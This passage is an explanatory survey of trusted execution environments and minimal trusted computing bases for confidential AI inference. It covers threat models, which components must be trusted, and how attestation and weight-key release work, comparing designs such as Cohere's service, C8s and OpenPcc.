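# Trusted execution environments and minimal trusted computing bases for AI inference

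## Trusted execution environments and the parties to an AI inference request

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated region of a computer, designed to keep its code and data inaccessible to the machine's operating system, hypervisor and administrators. The hypervisor is the software that creates and schedules virtual machines on a server, so that several customers can share one physical computer. Chip makers and cloud companies sell the technique as "confidential computing". Encryption has long protected data on disk and on the network, and a TEE is meant to protect data while a processor is working on it.

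The main use of trusted execution environments in AI is inference, the running of a trained model on someone's input. Users send medical, legal and commercial material to models on servers owned by someone else. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored on the same servers, sometimes outside the control of the company that paid to train them.

### One prompt through an ordinary service

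Suppose a lawyer pastes a draft settlement into a chat assistant. A small company runs the assistant on virtual machines rented from a cloud provider, using a model trained by a third company. The lawyer's browser encrypts the text before sending it over the network. A load balancer or gateway at the edge of the service typically decrypts the request and passes it to an inference node, a machine with the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. The node processes the request as plain text and returns the answer by the same route.

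Four parties can read the settlement on the way:

- The service operator can, since its gateway and its inference software both handle the text. So can any of its engineers who are able to switch on request logging.
- Whoever runs the platform layer can, through monitoring agents, telemetry pipelines and the administration interfaces that let staff copy or reconfigure a running machine.
- The cloud provider can, because its hypervisor and host kernel control the memory of every virtual machine on the server.
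- The model owner can, if it hosts the model itself or supplies the software that serves it.

*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for confidential inference, gives much the same list (hypervisor, host kernel, telemetry, administrative interfaces) and adds that any one of these is enough to expose the user's data.

A customer's data can be exposed without malice. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article about AMD's version of the technology, lists bugs in the provider's software and stray crash dumps as threats alongside malicious insiders, and warns that the customer often cannot detect any of them. It compares the customer to a tenant who expects the landlord not to go through the drawers. On an ordinary cloud server, nothing in the hardware stops the provider from looking through the customer's data.

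### Why the processor needs the text in the clear

Ordinary encryption can't keep a prompt secret while the model processes it. Inference software turns the prompt into lists of numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the ordinary way gives meaningless results. The computation therefore needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

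Homomorphic encryption allows a server to compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the client can decrypt. CKKS, the scheme that researchers favour for language models, supports addition, multiplication and rotation of encrypted vectors and little else. Language models also need exponentials, divisions and square roots, which CKKS can only approximate with polynomials or iterative formulas. A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of successive multiplications before a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping must refresh it.

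The result is slow. *OpenPcc* puts one such system, THOR, at about 0.2 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. This is probably a reading speed, because THOR ran BERT-Base, a small model that reads text but does not write it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists THOR's time for one BERT-Base inference as 602 seconds, which works out at about 0.2 tokens a second if the input was 128 tokens long.

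Newer systems are much faster. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model with eight billion weights on an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. THOR's method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Later work by You and colleagues cut the time to process 128 encrypted input tokens to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Generating output is still slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report a little under 100 seconds per output token on a GPU, also with Llama-3-8B. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about eight hours. Llama-3-8B is also small compared with the largest models, which have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly, but it is still a long way from being practical for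 a chat assistant.

Fan and colleagues' design has limits besides speed. The server holds the weights in plaintext, so the encryption does not protect a model owner who does not trust the server. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. Secure multi-party computation, a related approach, splits the data among several parties so that none of them sees all of it. It can handle fairly large models, but the parties have to exchange a lot of data during inference, and the user typically has to trust them not to collude.

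A TEE leaves data unencrypted only inside a part of the machine that the hardware isolates. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that AMD's technology slowed a standard integer benchmark for processors by about 4%. The benchmark did not measure AI inference, but the slowdown is clearly far smaller than that of homomorphic encryption, which takes minutes per prompt. However, the user must trust a chip and its manufacturer, whereas homomorphic encryption relies on a mathematical assumption.

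### How the hardware keeps the hypervisor out

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a system is all the hardware, firmware, software and parties whose failure could break the system's stated guarantee. According to the documentation of Mithril Security, a vendor in this field, calling a component "trusted" means only that a bug or vulnerability in it could affect the application. On an ordinary server, the TCB includes the application, the operating system, the hypervisor and the hardware. A TEE is supposed to remove the hypervisor and the rest of the host, meaning everything on the server outside the TEE, from the TCB.

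Traditionally, code in a more privileged processor ring could access everything in the less privileged rings. Under AMD's SEV-SNP, which began shipping in early 2021, the hypervisor still schedules virtual machines and allocates their memory, but it can no longer read or change that memory's contents.

The first protection is memory encryption. The processor gives each protected virtual machine a random key when it boots, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. Software never handles the key, and a hypervisor that dumps the machine's memory gets ciphertext. The virtual machine marks each page of its memory as private or shared, and the engine uses the machine's own key only for private pages. The virtual machine communicates with the outside through shared pages, so software must separately encrypt any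 secrets that pass through them.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because the hypervisor also manages the page tables, which map a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. Without decrypting anything, it could swap two pages or overwrite a page with an older copy of its ciphertext, leaving the virtual machine with stale data. AMD addresses this with the reverse map table, which has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory. The entry records who owns the page and, for a virtual machine's page, its address in that machine. To give a page to a virtual machine, the hypervisor has to use a special processor instruction that updates the entry. After that, the processor raises a fault if the hypervisor tries to write to the page, and blocks access if the hypervisor maps the page to an address that doesn't match the entry.

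Intel's counterpart is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). Intel's white paper describes a new processor mode that hosts a security module, which Intel supplies and signs. The module sits between the hypervisor and the protected virtual machine and manages their separation. The other mechanisms resemble AMD's. CCZoo's *TDX Overview* lists AES-128 encryption, protected page tables for private addresses, a table that tracks page allocation, and a 28-bit integrity code and an ownership bit for each piece of private memory.

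These protections help the lawyer only if the provider has turned them on, and a protected machine looks like any other from the outside. The hardware therefore also produces evidence that they are on. It computes a cryptographic hash, called the measurement, of the code and configuration that the host loaded into the TEE. It then signs a statement, called an attestation, that reports the measurement and the state of the platform. A verifier, which may be a program on the lawyer's own laptop, checks the attestation against expected values before anything confidential leaves the laptop. Trusting the signature means trusting the hardware key behind it and the vendor that certifies that key, which together form its root of trust.

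### Enclaves, confidential virtual machines and Nitro

Commercial TEEs differ in how much they enclose, and in who has to be honest for the enclosure to hold.

| Technology | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | Intel's processor | Intel, and the author of the enclosed code |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's processor and its signed module | Intel, and the authors of everything inside the virtual machine |
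| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's processor and the firmware of its security processor | AMD, and the authors of everything inside the virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A stripped-down virtual machine beside the customer's own | AWS's hypervisor and AWS-designed chips | AWS, and the author of the enclosed code |

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which date from 2015, have the narrowest trust boundary. It excludes even the operating system, which keeps the TCB small, but developers have to rewrite applications to run inside it. Inference in SGX is still possible, and *OpenPcc* mentions a Python-based runtime that Steiakakis and Vasiliadis built for it in 2026.

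TDX and SEV-SNP produce confidential virtual machines (CVMs), which run existing applications unchanged. This convenience has made CVMs the usual base for AI work, but a CVM's TCB includes its whole operating system and every service running on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this adds attack surface that a leaner TEE could avoid.

Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, rely on the hypervisor for isolation, unlike SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, which remove it from the TCB. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes an enclave as a separate virtual machine with no persistent storage, interactive login or external network. Its only connection is a local socket to the "parent instance", the customer's own virtual machine, and even an administrator of the parent instance cannot see inside the enclave. This protects customers against their own staff and their own compromised software. Customers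 must still trust AWS, because it designed the hypervisor and the root of trust is in its silicon. Mithril Security quotes AWS as saying that an enclave has the same protection from the cloud operator as a normal Nitro-based instance.

AWS states that, by design, its operators have no mechanism to access a Nitro-based instance or the data that customers send to a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders have trouble checking such a claim, although the security firm NCC Group reviewed this one in 2023. AWS (2026) has since announced a Nitro Isolation Engine with formally verified isolation of virtual machines, meaning a mathematical proof about the design or code. That is better evidence than a promise, but the user still relies on AWS to run what it verified. *OpenPcc* similarly objects that the operator and the root of trust are essentially the same party in Apple's Private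 Cloud Compute, the service behind Apple's AI features.

### Two assets and three parties

A confidential inference system may have to protect both user data (the model's inputs and outputs, such as the lawyer's text) and the model itself (its weights and architecture). Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two as independent. For instance, if the client's encryption ends at the provider's gateway and the provider forwards the prompt to the TEE, the weights may be safe even though the provider can read every conversation.

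They also reduce the parties to three: the user, the model owner and the service provider, which supplies the computers or a ready-made inference service. (The lawyer's assistant company both rents from a provider and acts as one to its users.) Each party has reasons not to trust the other two.

The user risks having the provider read the prompt from memory and having the model owner's software log it. A TEE by itself addresses only the first risk. A user who cannot inspect the program inside the TEE must still trust the model owner not to log the prompt. The model owner wants to deploy on other people's machines without revealing the weights. Sometimes those machines belong to the customer, who is then both user and provider and has physical access to the server. Remote users are also a risk, since they may try to extract the model through the service.

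The provider has no secret of its own in the computation, but it wants to show the other two parties that it cannot access theirs. It also cannot simply trust the model owner's program, because a program that the model owner builds alone may contain a hidden function that reveals customers' data. A user's input can be hostile too, since a bug in the code that parses it may let an attacker take over the program inside the TEE. In the white paper's threat model, every party therefore treats the other two as attackers, and an attacker may control everything outside the TEE.

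### The guarantee as vendors and researchers state it

The usual claim is that a TEE protects prompts and weights against compromised operators, misconfigured hypervisors and insiders, but not against physical attacks. TEEs are designed to protect against the first three. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng et al., 2023), a paper from IBM Research, describes the host platform under TDX as untrustworthy or adversarial from the outset.

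AMD's own list of exclusions bears on the second half of the claim. In slides on SEV-SNP, Singh excludes attacks on the voltage or data buses of a running system. He also excludes availability, since the hypervisor keeps control of scheduling and can stop the virtual machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the guarantees of trusted computers into confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a TEE of this kind aims for the first two. The slides also exclude certain side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as cache use or page faults. This last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the claim, because a hypervisor can observe page faults without anyone touching the hardware.

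Sources also differ on which physical attacks are covered. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting against the host and physical attacks, without qualification. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, treats simpler physical attacks, such as snooping on a memory bus, as in scope and excludes only sophisticated ones. AMD (2020) was more cautious in its white paper introducing SEV-SNP, asking readers to treat each description as a goal rather than a guarantee.

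Whether a TEE protects against physical attacks matters a good deal to model owners. A report on securing model weights by the research organisation RAND, as summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets its two highest security levels for models whose theft would be dangerous, and requires TEEs at those levels to protect against physical attacks. Excluding physical access also makes it unclear which insiders the claim covers, since a technician with a badge to the server hall is an insider who has physical access.

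## Which parts of an inference stack must be trusted and which may be arbitrary

The usual claim is that a TEE keeps out compromised operators, misconfigured hypervisors and insiders. This holds only if the protection does not rely on any component they control. The TCB consists of the components that the stated guarantee relies on. The rest may be arbitrary, meaning that they may behave in any way, even maliciously, without breaking the guarantee.

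### What the guarantee promises

Let x be the prompt, w the weights and F the program in the TEE. Let L(x, w) be the leakage, which is what an outsider learns even when the TEE works as designed, such as message lengths and timing. Whatever the arbitrary components do, two things should hold:

- They learn nothing about x and w beyond L(x, w). More exactly, a simulator that knows only L(x, w) could produce a record of everything they see, and nobody could feasibly tell it from the real record.
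- The client receives an output of F on x and w, or else an error.

Suppose two lawyers send different settlements of the same length, and the model's answers also match in length and timing. If L covers only lengths and timing, even a malicious host must not be able to tell which request contains which settlement.

Neither condition guarantees availability. If the host stops the virtual machine, the client gets an error or no answer. When a model owner wants to protect the weights from users, the leakage must also include the model's answers, since they may reveal something about the weights.

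Cryptographers often define secrecy through a simulator of this kind, but papers on confidential inference tend to state the idea in words. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) comes close to the definition. It describes a design that runs confidential workloads under Kubernetes, the standard software for deciding which programs run on which machines in a cluster. The design treats every component outside a protected boundary as potentially hostile, and none of its confidentiality or integrity guarantees depend on those components behaving correctly.

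Pattern Labs and Anthropic also assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE. They also quote a weaker aim from the Confidential Computing Consortium, that access by the platform's owner should no longer be an "economically or logically viable attack". A system that costs a million dollars to attack might meet this aim when it protects a lawyer's settlement but not when it protects the weights of a leading model.

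The second condition depends on the client noticing when something is wrong. In the service that Cohere's *verifying deployment* describes, client-side software checks the attestation in every session and refuses the connection if any check fails. Authenticated encryption then protects the open session, so a message altered in transit fails to decrypt. However, *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that customers can neither enable a TEE nor verify its attestation unless the provider exposes it, so TEEs protect only against providers that are willing to be checked.

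The guarantee also doesn't require F to be a good program. A program that posted every prompt on a public website would satisfy it, with L equal to the whole prompt, so someone has to examine the program to establish that L is small. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, in practice the parties agree on signed artifacts, measured builds, permitted network paths and logging rules, and don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may still call for a source review or an outside audit.

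### Placing each component

A component must be trusted if it handles plaintext or the keys that decrypt it, or if it helps decide which code receives them. The table applies this test to the common setup in which a CVM runs the inference software and a GPU with its own confidential mode does most of the arithmetic.

| Component | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and firmware | Trusted | They hold the memory encryption keys, enforce isolation and sign the attestation |
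| GPU and firmware | Trusted | They compute on prompts and weights in plaintext, and report whether the GPU's protection is on |
| Guest kernel | Trusted | It can read the memory of every program in the CVM |
| GPU driver in the guest | Trusted | It sets up the protected link and handles data on its way to the GPU |
| Inference server | Trusted | It handles prompts in plaintext and could log them |
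| Weights | Arbitrary for prompt secrecy in simple chat, trusted for the choice of model | They are only numbers, but they determine the answer |
| Build pipeline | Trusted, unless others can reproduce its output | It determines what code the approved measurement stands for |
| Verifier | Trusted | It could accept a fake TEE or a harmful program |
| Client | Trusted | It holds the plaintext and decides whether to send it |
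| Hypervisor | Arbitrary | It sees ciphertext, and the processor blocks attempts to alter or remap private memory |
| Orchestrator | Arbitrary, if the guest refuses unapproved programs and commands | It chooses where and when programs run, but not which programs may see plaintext |
| Load balancer | Arbitrary, if encryption ends inside the TEE | It forwards ciphertext |
| Storage | Arbitrary, if the guest checks what it loads | It holds encrypted files |
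| Network | Arbitrary | It carries ciphertext |

The CPU side has to be trusted even though the GPU does most of the computation. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, explains that a CPU process launches the GPU's programs, handles the plaintext and the weights, and converts text into tokens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch an alternative in which data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, so the CPU only forwards it and could run arbitrary software. However, Asad and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CPU with its own TEE.

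*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode together protect prompts, intermediate results and weights in CPU memory, on the link between CPU and GPU, in GPU memory and on the NVLink connections between GPUs.

Some names in the table can mislead. The GPU driver that must be trusted is the one inside the guest, while the host's drivers may be arbitrary. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists virtual firmware, which starts the guest, as part of the host's launch software. The host supplies this firmware, but it runs inside the CVM, so the measurement has to cover it. The same appendix gives the server's BIOS a role in memory encryption and device attestation, whereas Asad and colleagues put the BIOS on the untrusted side. The two accounts are compatible only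 if the processor checks how the BIOS has configured it and refuses or reports unsafe settings.

Weights are the hardest part to classify as trusted or arbitrary. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the program in the TEE is a loader that can run many models. Its measurement identifies the loader but not the model it has loaded, so a client who wants to know which model produced a response also needs a hash of the weights. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) treats models, fine-tuned adapters and prompts as untrusted until the system has measured them and added them to the attested identity.

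In a plain chat, malicious weights have little opportunity to expose a user's prompt, because the answer goes back encrypted to that user. But if an agent can call outside tools, its weights influence what it sends to other services, so malicious weights could expose the prompt that way. Some file formats for weights can also carry code that runs on loading, so a malicious file in such a format is a malicious program.

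Papers often call a component untrusted but still limit how it may misbehave. *SpliTEE* (2026), for example, calls the GPU it uses outside the TEE untrusted, but assumes that it carries out every computation as specified. Under this assumption, the provider may observe the GPU but not tamper with it.

The TCB also differs from the attestation boundary. Asad and colleagues place a component inside that boundary only if its software is measurable, it runs in an environment that supports confidential computing, and a chain of evidence connects the hardware's root of trust to the running component. The company that owns the building meets none of these conditions, yet the guarantee depends on it. Conversely, an attested router that handles only ciphertext can be inside the boundary even though the secrecy of prompts doesn't depend on it.

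### Cohere's seven trusted parts

Cohere, a developer of language models, sells a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* lists what a customer has to trust:

1. the CPU hardware and firmware behind the CVM
2. NVIDIA's GPU hardware and confidential-computing firmware
3. Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks attestations
4. the reproducible build pipeline that produces the virtual machine's image and registers its measurements
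5. the container policy and startup data, which constrain what the guest runs
6. the container images (packaged programs) that run inside the CVM
7. the customer's own client environment

The untrusted list includes Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the Kubernetes control plane and worker nodes, the load balancer, the network, and the component that creates the CVM. This closely matches the table. The guest kernel is part of the image that the pipeline builds, and the inference server also runs inside the CVM. Neither list includes the weights.

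The third entry applies only to one version of the service. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence when the service runs on Intel TDX. On AMD SEV-SNP, a proxy on the customer's side appraises it directly. This proxy still consults an NVIDIA service about the GPU, so the AMD version also depends on an outside verifier, NVIDIA instead of Intel. The proxy signs its result with a temporary key, and Cohere acknowledges that a third party cannot verify that result afterwards. A third party can check Intel's signed token, which might matter to a law firm that has to account for its handling of a client's file.

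Cohere is on the untrusted list, but it also writes trusted code, including the proxy that does the checking on the customer's side. Cohere argues that customers need not take its word because the relevant code is open source and the build is reproducible, so anyone can repeat the build and compare the result. A customer who installs the proxy and accepts the published measurements is still trusting Cohere unless they, or someone independent they rely on, have made that comparison.

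To a smaller extent, customers must also trust some of the cloud provider's code, although the provider is on the untrusted list. Below the two lists, Cohere says that the hardware vendor and the cloud platform supply some closed-source low-level firmware and virtual-device components, which the customer has to trust as part of the root of trust. Attestation can show that these components are genuine and at a known version, but customers cannot inspect them.

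### How C8s and OpenPcc compare

C8s's counterpart to Intel Trust Authority is its certificate distribution service, which runs in its own CVM, checks other machines' attestations, and issues certificates to those that pass. Unlike Cohere, C8s also lists the party that physically hosts the machine as trusted.

In most clouds, the company that owns the servers also runs the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues trust that company not to probe the hardware but distrust everything it does in software. Allen and colleagues similarly say that customers must trust cloud providers to secure the hardware against physical attacks. Cohere describes attacks requiring deep physical access as a residual risk, but does not name the cloud provider as a party that could use such access to break the guarantee.

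C8s offers two kinds of load balancer. By default, the client's encryption ends at a router in a CVM. The router briefly holds the request in plaintext before encrypting it again for the inference server, so it has to be trusted. In the optional version, the client encrypts the request to the inference server's own key and the router reads only an address label. A compromised router then exposes routing information but no prompts. Cohere's load balancer also handles only ciphertext.

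The C8s operator is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. Asad and colleagues treat staff with privileged access as untrusted, but the operator signs the list of programs that the cluster may run, and could get a harmful program accepted by adding it to the list. A build system inside a TEE ties each program to its source code, but it would also build harmful source code. Asad and colleagues say in one passage that the operator cannot forge the list because the build system signs it, but in another they leave the choice of approved programs to the operator.

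The paper's conclusion acknowledges a remaining "operator-side circularity" and proposes a permanent public log of past lists. The certificate service shows only the current list and the previous one, so a harmful entry would no longer be visible after two more updates. A log would keep it visible, but would expose a harmful program only after the operator had approved it.

*OpenPcc* draws its trust boundary around the inference node alone. It is inconsistent about the gateway, which routes encrypted requests to the nodes and caches their attestations. According to the overview, the gateway doesn't need a TEE because it holds no session keys and never sees plaintext, but the design section and security analysis describe it as running in an attested CVM. In the experiment, the gateway ran in an ordinary virtual machine without TDX.

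The gateway needs no TEE to keep prompts secret, and it had none in the measured prototype. The client itself verifies the inference node and encrypts the request to a public key whose private key stays in that node, so a malicious gateway can drop or misdirect the request but not read it. The gateway does learn the user's network address, because the prototype lacks the privacy relay that the design calls for. A TEE would do little to prevent this, because the host could still read the address from incoming traffic.

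### Less code and fewer parties

A TCB can be minimal in the sense of containing little code, or in the sense of involving few parties.

Less trusted code means fewer places for a bug that exposes prompts. For this reason, *GuardAIn* objects to accelerator designs that require a TEE on the CPU, and even more to those that require a whole CVM. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) reduces the trusted code by placing only the trusted components of its serving system and the GPU computation inside TEEs, while the remaining components handle encrypted data.

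A CVM can also be divided internally. Bodea and colleagues explain that CVMs have no built-in sandboxing and by default run all their code at the same privilege level, so one compromised program can reach its neighbours. Their system, Omega, uses privilege levels in AMD's hardware to separate a small monitor, a runtime that enforces policy, and the agents and model service. This reduces what a bug in an agent can reach, though the CVM still contains a large amount of code.

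Fewer parties means fewer companies that someone could bribe, hack or legally compel. But counting parties can be misleading, because it matters most which of them could break the guarantee alone. Apple's Private Cloud Compute involves fewer parties than *OpenPcc* because Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. *OpenPcc* brings in Intel and NVIDIA so that the operator cannot vouch for itself. A dishonest Intel could sign a false attestation, but it would still need somebody to send the client's traffic to the false machine. *OpenPcc*'s arrangement is therefore better in this respect, even though it involves more parties.

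The aims of trusting fewer parties and trusting less code can also conflict. When Cohere's customers run on AMD hardware, they don't have to trust Intel, but the proxy on their own machines has to contain more of the checking code.

### Seven parts that each fail 2% of the time

As a rough estimate, suppose that each of the seven parts on Cohere's list has an independent 2% chance of failing over some period, and that any single failure breaks the guarantee. The chance that the guarantee breaks is then 1 − 0.98^7, or about 13%.

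The 2% is made up for illustration, but the calculation shows how small risks add up. Removing one of the seven parts reduces the total to about 11%, while halving the failure rate of every part reduces it to about 7%.

The parts probably don't fail independently. On TDX, Intel supplies both the processor and the service that checks its attestations. Cohere is responsible for the build pipeline and much of what runs in the guest. A stolen credential or a bad engineering habit at either company could affect several parts at once. If the parts from each supplier always failed together, the seven parts would behave more like four (Intel, NVIDIA, Cohere and the customer), and the total would be about 8%.

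That lower figure gives only limited reassurance. Some of the seven parts exist to catch failures in others, and they are of little use if they fail at the same time. An attacker inside Cohere's release process might alter both the program in the TEE and the client proxy meant to detect the change. A flaw in one processor design also affects every customer who uses it. And attackers pick the weakest part rather than a random one, so an average failure rate may not be very informative.

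### A compromised operator

Suppose an attacker takes over the company that runs the lawyer's assistant. The attacker has full control of the host, administrator rights in Kubernetes, and access to storage and the network. There are several things to try:

- Dumping the virtual machine's memory produces ciphertext.
- Starting a malicious container beside the inference server fails under C8s, because software on the protected node compares each container's hash with a signed list before letting it start.
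- Adding a rogue machine to the cluster fails, because the machine cannot produce a valid attestation.
- Sending the lawyer's request to an unprotected server fails, because only the attested server has the key to decrypt it.
- Replacing the inference server with a version that logs prompts changes the measurement, and the client refuses to connect.

The only remaining attack is denial of service, which the guarantee allows. In theory, the argument therefore holds for an operator who controls only the machines.

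The last item on the list depends on the client checking the right measurement. *OpenPcc* says in its security analysis that the measurements cover firmware, kernel and application code, but its description of the client it has built names only one CPU-side measurement, a digest of the virtual firmware. If the client checks nothing else on that side, an attacker could change the inference server without changing the firmware and still pass the client's check. The prototype also boots from a standard Debian image, and the whole system does not yet have a reproducible build, so outsiders could not match even a full measurement to public source code.

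A TEE gives weaker protection against an operator who also publishes the software it runs, as operators often do. NVIDIA states that its platform does not protect against a malicious guest image from the model provider, an application that logs its own inputs, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release. An attacker who controls the release process can get a harmful program approved, and so does not need to break the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all parties need access to the source code, and that the build should be reproducible or otherwise verifiable.

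### A misconfigured hypervisor and a misconfigured guest

A misconfigured hypervisor can interrupt the lawyer's service but should not expose the lawyer's data, because the guarantee already covers a malicious hypervisor, which could do the same things deliberately. If the hypervisor maps a private page to the wrong place, the processor blocks the access. If the host starts the GPU without its confidential mode, the GPU's attestation shows this and the client refuses to connect.

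The claim about misconfigured hypervisors holds for SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, but not for every product sold as confidential computing. AWS Nitro Enclaves, for example, rely on the hypervisor for isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accordingly list hypervisor flaws that defeat isolation or allow forged attestations among the risks of confidential inference.

A misconfigured guest is much more dangerous. If an engineer leaves request logging or remote login enabled in the image, the hardware still measures the image correctly and the attestation reports that measurement correctly. A verifier whose expected value came from the same build will then accept it. Attestation can establish that the guest is the approved one, but not that it is safe. To address this, *OpenPcc* removes remote login, shells, privileged accounts and the package manager from the image.

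In one C8s configuration, several containers run on a node that is a single CVM, and only that CVM's Linux kernel separates them. Asad and colleagues warn that a kernel exploit or a misconfigured security setting would let these containers read each other's memory, just as on an ordinary server. They recommend either limiting each node to one customer or using the default configuration, which gives each group of containers its own CVM.

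The verification policy can be wrong too. *OpenPcc*'s client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", meaning the platform lacks current security updates. This may be convenient in a prototype, but it would expose a real service to flaws that the vendor has already fixed. C8s instead sets a minimum version, and a machine below it cannot renew its certificate. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about policies that accept a TEE in debug mode, which lets an attacker watch the program run. They also describe attackers who bring back a retired program with a known flaw because nobody removed its measurement from the approved list. The rules for releasing decryption keys can fail in similar ways.

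Pattern Labs and Anthropic call mistakes of this kind "introduced" risks, as opposed to the "systemic" risks of flawed hardware, compromised suppliers or broken cryptography. The distinction is useful because the usual claim covers misconfiguration only on the host, where a TEE is designed to tolerate it. The operator's engineers can still misconfigure the guest or the policy, and the hardware will not correct those errors.

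### Which insiders the argument covers

Insiders have very different kinds of access. A cloud engineer who controls the hypervisor sees ciphertext, like the compromised operator above. Cohere's support staff should also see ciphertext, as long as they cannot log in to the guest.

It is less certain that Kubernetes administrators can be left untrusted. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that they can access the contents of CVMs. Memory encryption does not help if the guest runs an administrator's commands, and Kubernetes has a standard command for opening a shell in a running container. Cohere and C8s both exclude the Kubernetes control plane from their TCBs. That exclusion is justified only if something inside the guest blocks dangerous commands as well as unapproved programs, which is one reason to treat a container policy like Cohere's as trusted.

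A TEE offers little protection against engineers who can approve a release, change the list of accepted measurements or alter the rules for key release, because it relies on the verification process that gives them this power. Requiring several people to sign each release would make abuse harder, as would reproducible builds that outsiders check, but the hardware does not enforce these organisational measures by itself.

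The TEE's protection also does not cover technicians with access to the server hall. C8s assumes that they will not probe the memory bus, swap memory modules or use debug ports, and Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks altogether. The claim about insiders is therefore well supported for people who administer the host, but for those who write, approve or physically handle the system, it depends on controls outside the TEE.

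## How attestation and key release work, and what formal analysis has found

A TEE can't protect a prompt sent to the wrong machine, or model weights whose key is given to the wrong program. Attestation is meant to prevent both mistakes. The lawyer's client software checks the inference server before sending the settlement, and a key service checks the same server before releasing the key that decrypts the model.

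### From boot to the first token

When the host launches a CVM, the hardware hashes the first code it loads, usually the virtual firmware. The firmware hashes the kernel before starting it, and each later stage hashes the next, a procedure called measured boot. Every hash goes into a register that software can extend but not overwrite. If the register holds r and the next component is c, the new value is H(r ‖ H(c)), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Each program's hash is added to the register before the program runs, so a malicious program cannot remove its own record.

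Software inside the CVM then generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. In *OpenPcc*, an inference node makes one pair at startup and keeps it until it shuts down. Cocos AI, a platform for joint computation on private data, makes a new pair for every connection. *TLS and TEEs*, by Cocos AI's developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes the rest of the exchange in detail.

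The client sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. In Cocos AI the nonce is 64 bytes long. The software in the CVM computes SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce) and asks the processor for an attestation with this hash in the "report data", a field that AMD and Intel reserve for the guest's own use. The processor signs the field together with the measurement, which ties the key to the program. An attacker cannot replay an old attestation, because its hash would have been computed from a different nonce.

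The client first checks the signature. On AMD hardware, a chain of certificates leads from the chip's signing key to AMD's root key, and on Intel hardware the chain starts from an enclave that signs attestations. The client then compares the signed contents with its reference values. Cocos AI keeps these in a policy file, which can cover the hashes of the firmware, bootloader and kernel, the minimum firmware version, the chip's identifier and the guest's policy flags. Finally, the client recomputes the hash of the key and nonce, and refuses to connect if anything differs.

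In *OpenPcc*, the client then combines its own key pair with the node's public key to derive a session key and encrypts the prompt with that key. The node decrypts the prompt inside the CVM, passes it to the GPU over an encrypted link, and encrypts the first token before returning it.

*OpenPcc*'s gateway caches signed attestations, which reduces the main overhead of attestation to a few milliseconds per request. But a cached attestation cannot contain a nonce that the client has just chosen, so the cache lifetime must be short to keep attestations fresh. Each node also keeps one key pair for its lifetime, so anyone who obtained the private key could probably decrypt every request they had recorded since the node started.

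### Combining CPU and GPU evidence

The GPU produces its own signed evidence, with a root of trust at NVIDIA. Even if the CPU's evidence and the GPU's evidence are both valid, the two chips may not be working together. A malicious host could attach an unprotected GPU to a genuine CVM and present evidence from a protected GPU in another server.

Software inside the CVM can prevent this substitution. It sets up an encrypted session with the GPU using a standard protocol called SPDM, and it can refuse to send data to a GPU whose evidence fails the check. The client cannot observe this check, but the CPU's measurement shows whether the approved software that performs it is running. The client can therefore rely on the GPU evidence only if the CPU evidence is sound and the code it covers performs the check correctly.

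*OpenPcc* adds a "composite verifier", a third party that examines the evidence from both chips and signs a single token containing the node's public key and claims about the chips. The client checks the verifier's signature, the claims, and that the key in the token is the one it is about to use. This makes the client simpler but adds the composite verifier to the TCB.

### Releasing the key to the weights

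A model owner cannot simply build the decryption key into the program that runs in the TEE. The host loads that program from an ordinary file, and anyone with the file could extract the key. The owner instead stores encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage and leaves the key with a key-management service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the usual arrangement, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which never leaves the service, encrypts the data key. Loading the model then takes four steps:

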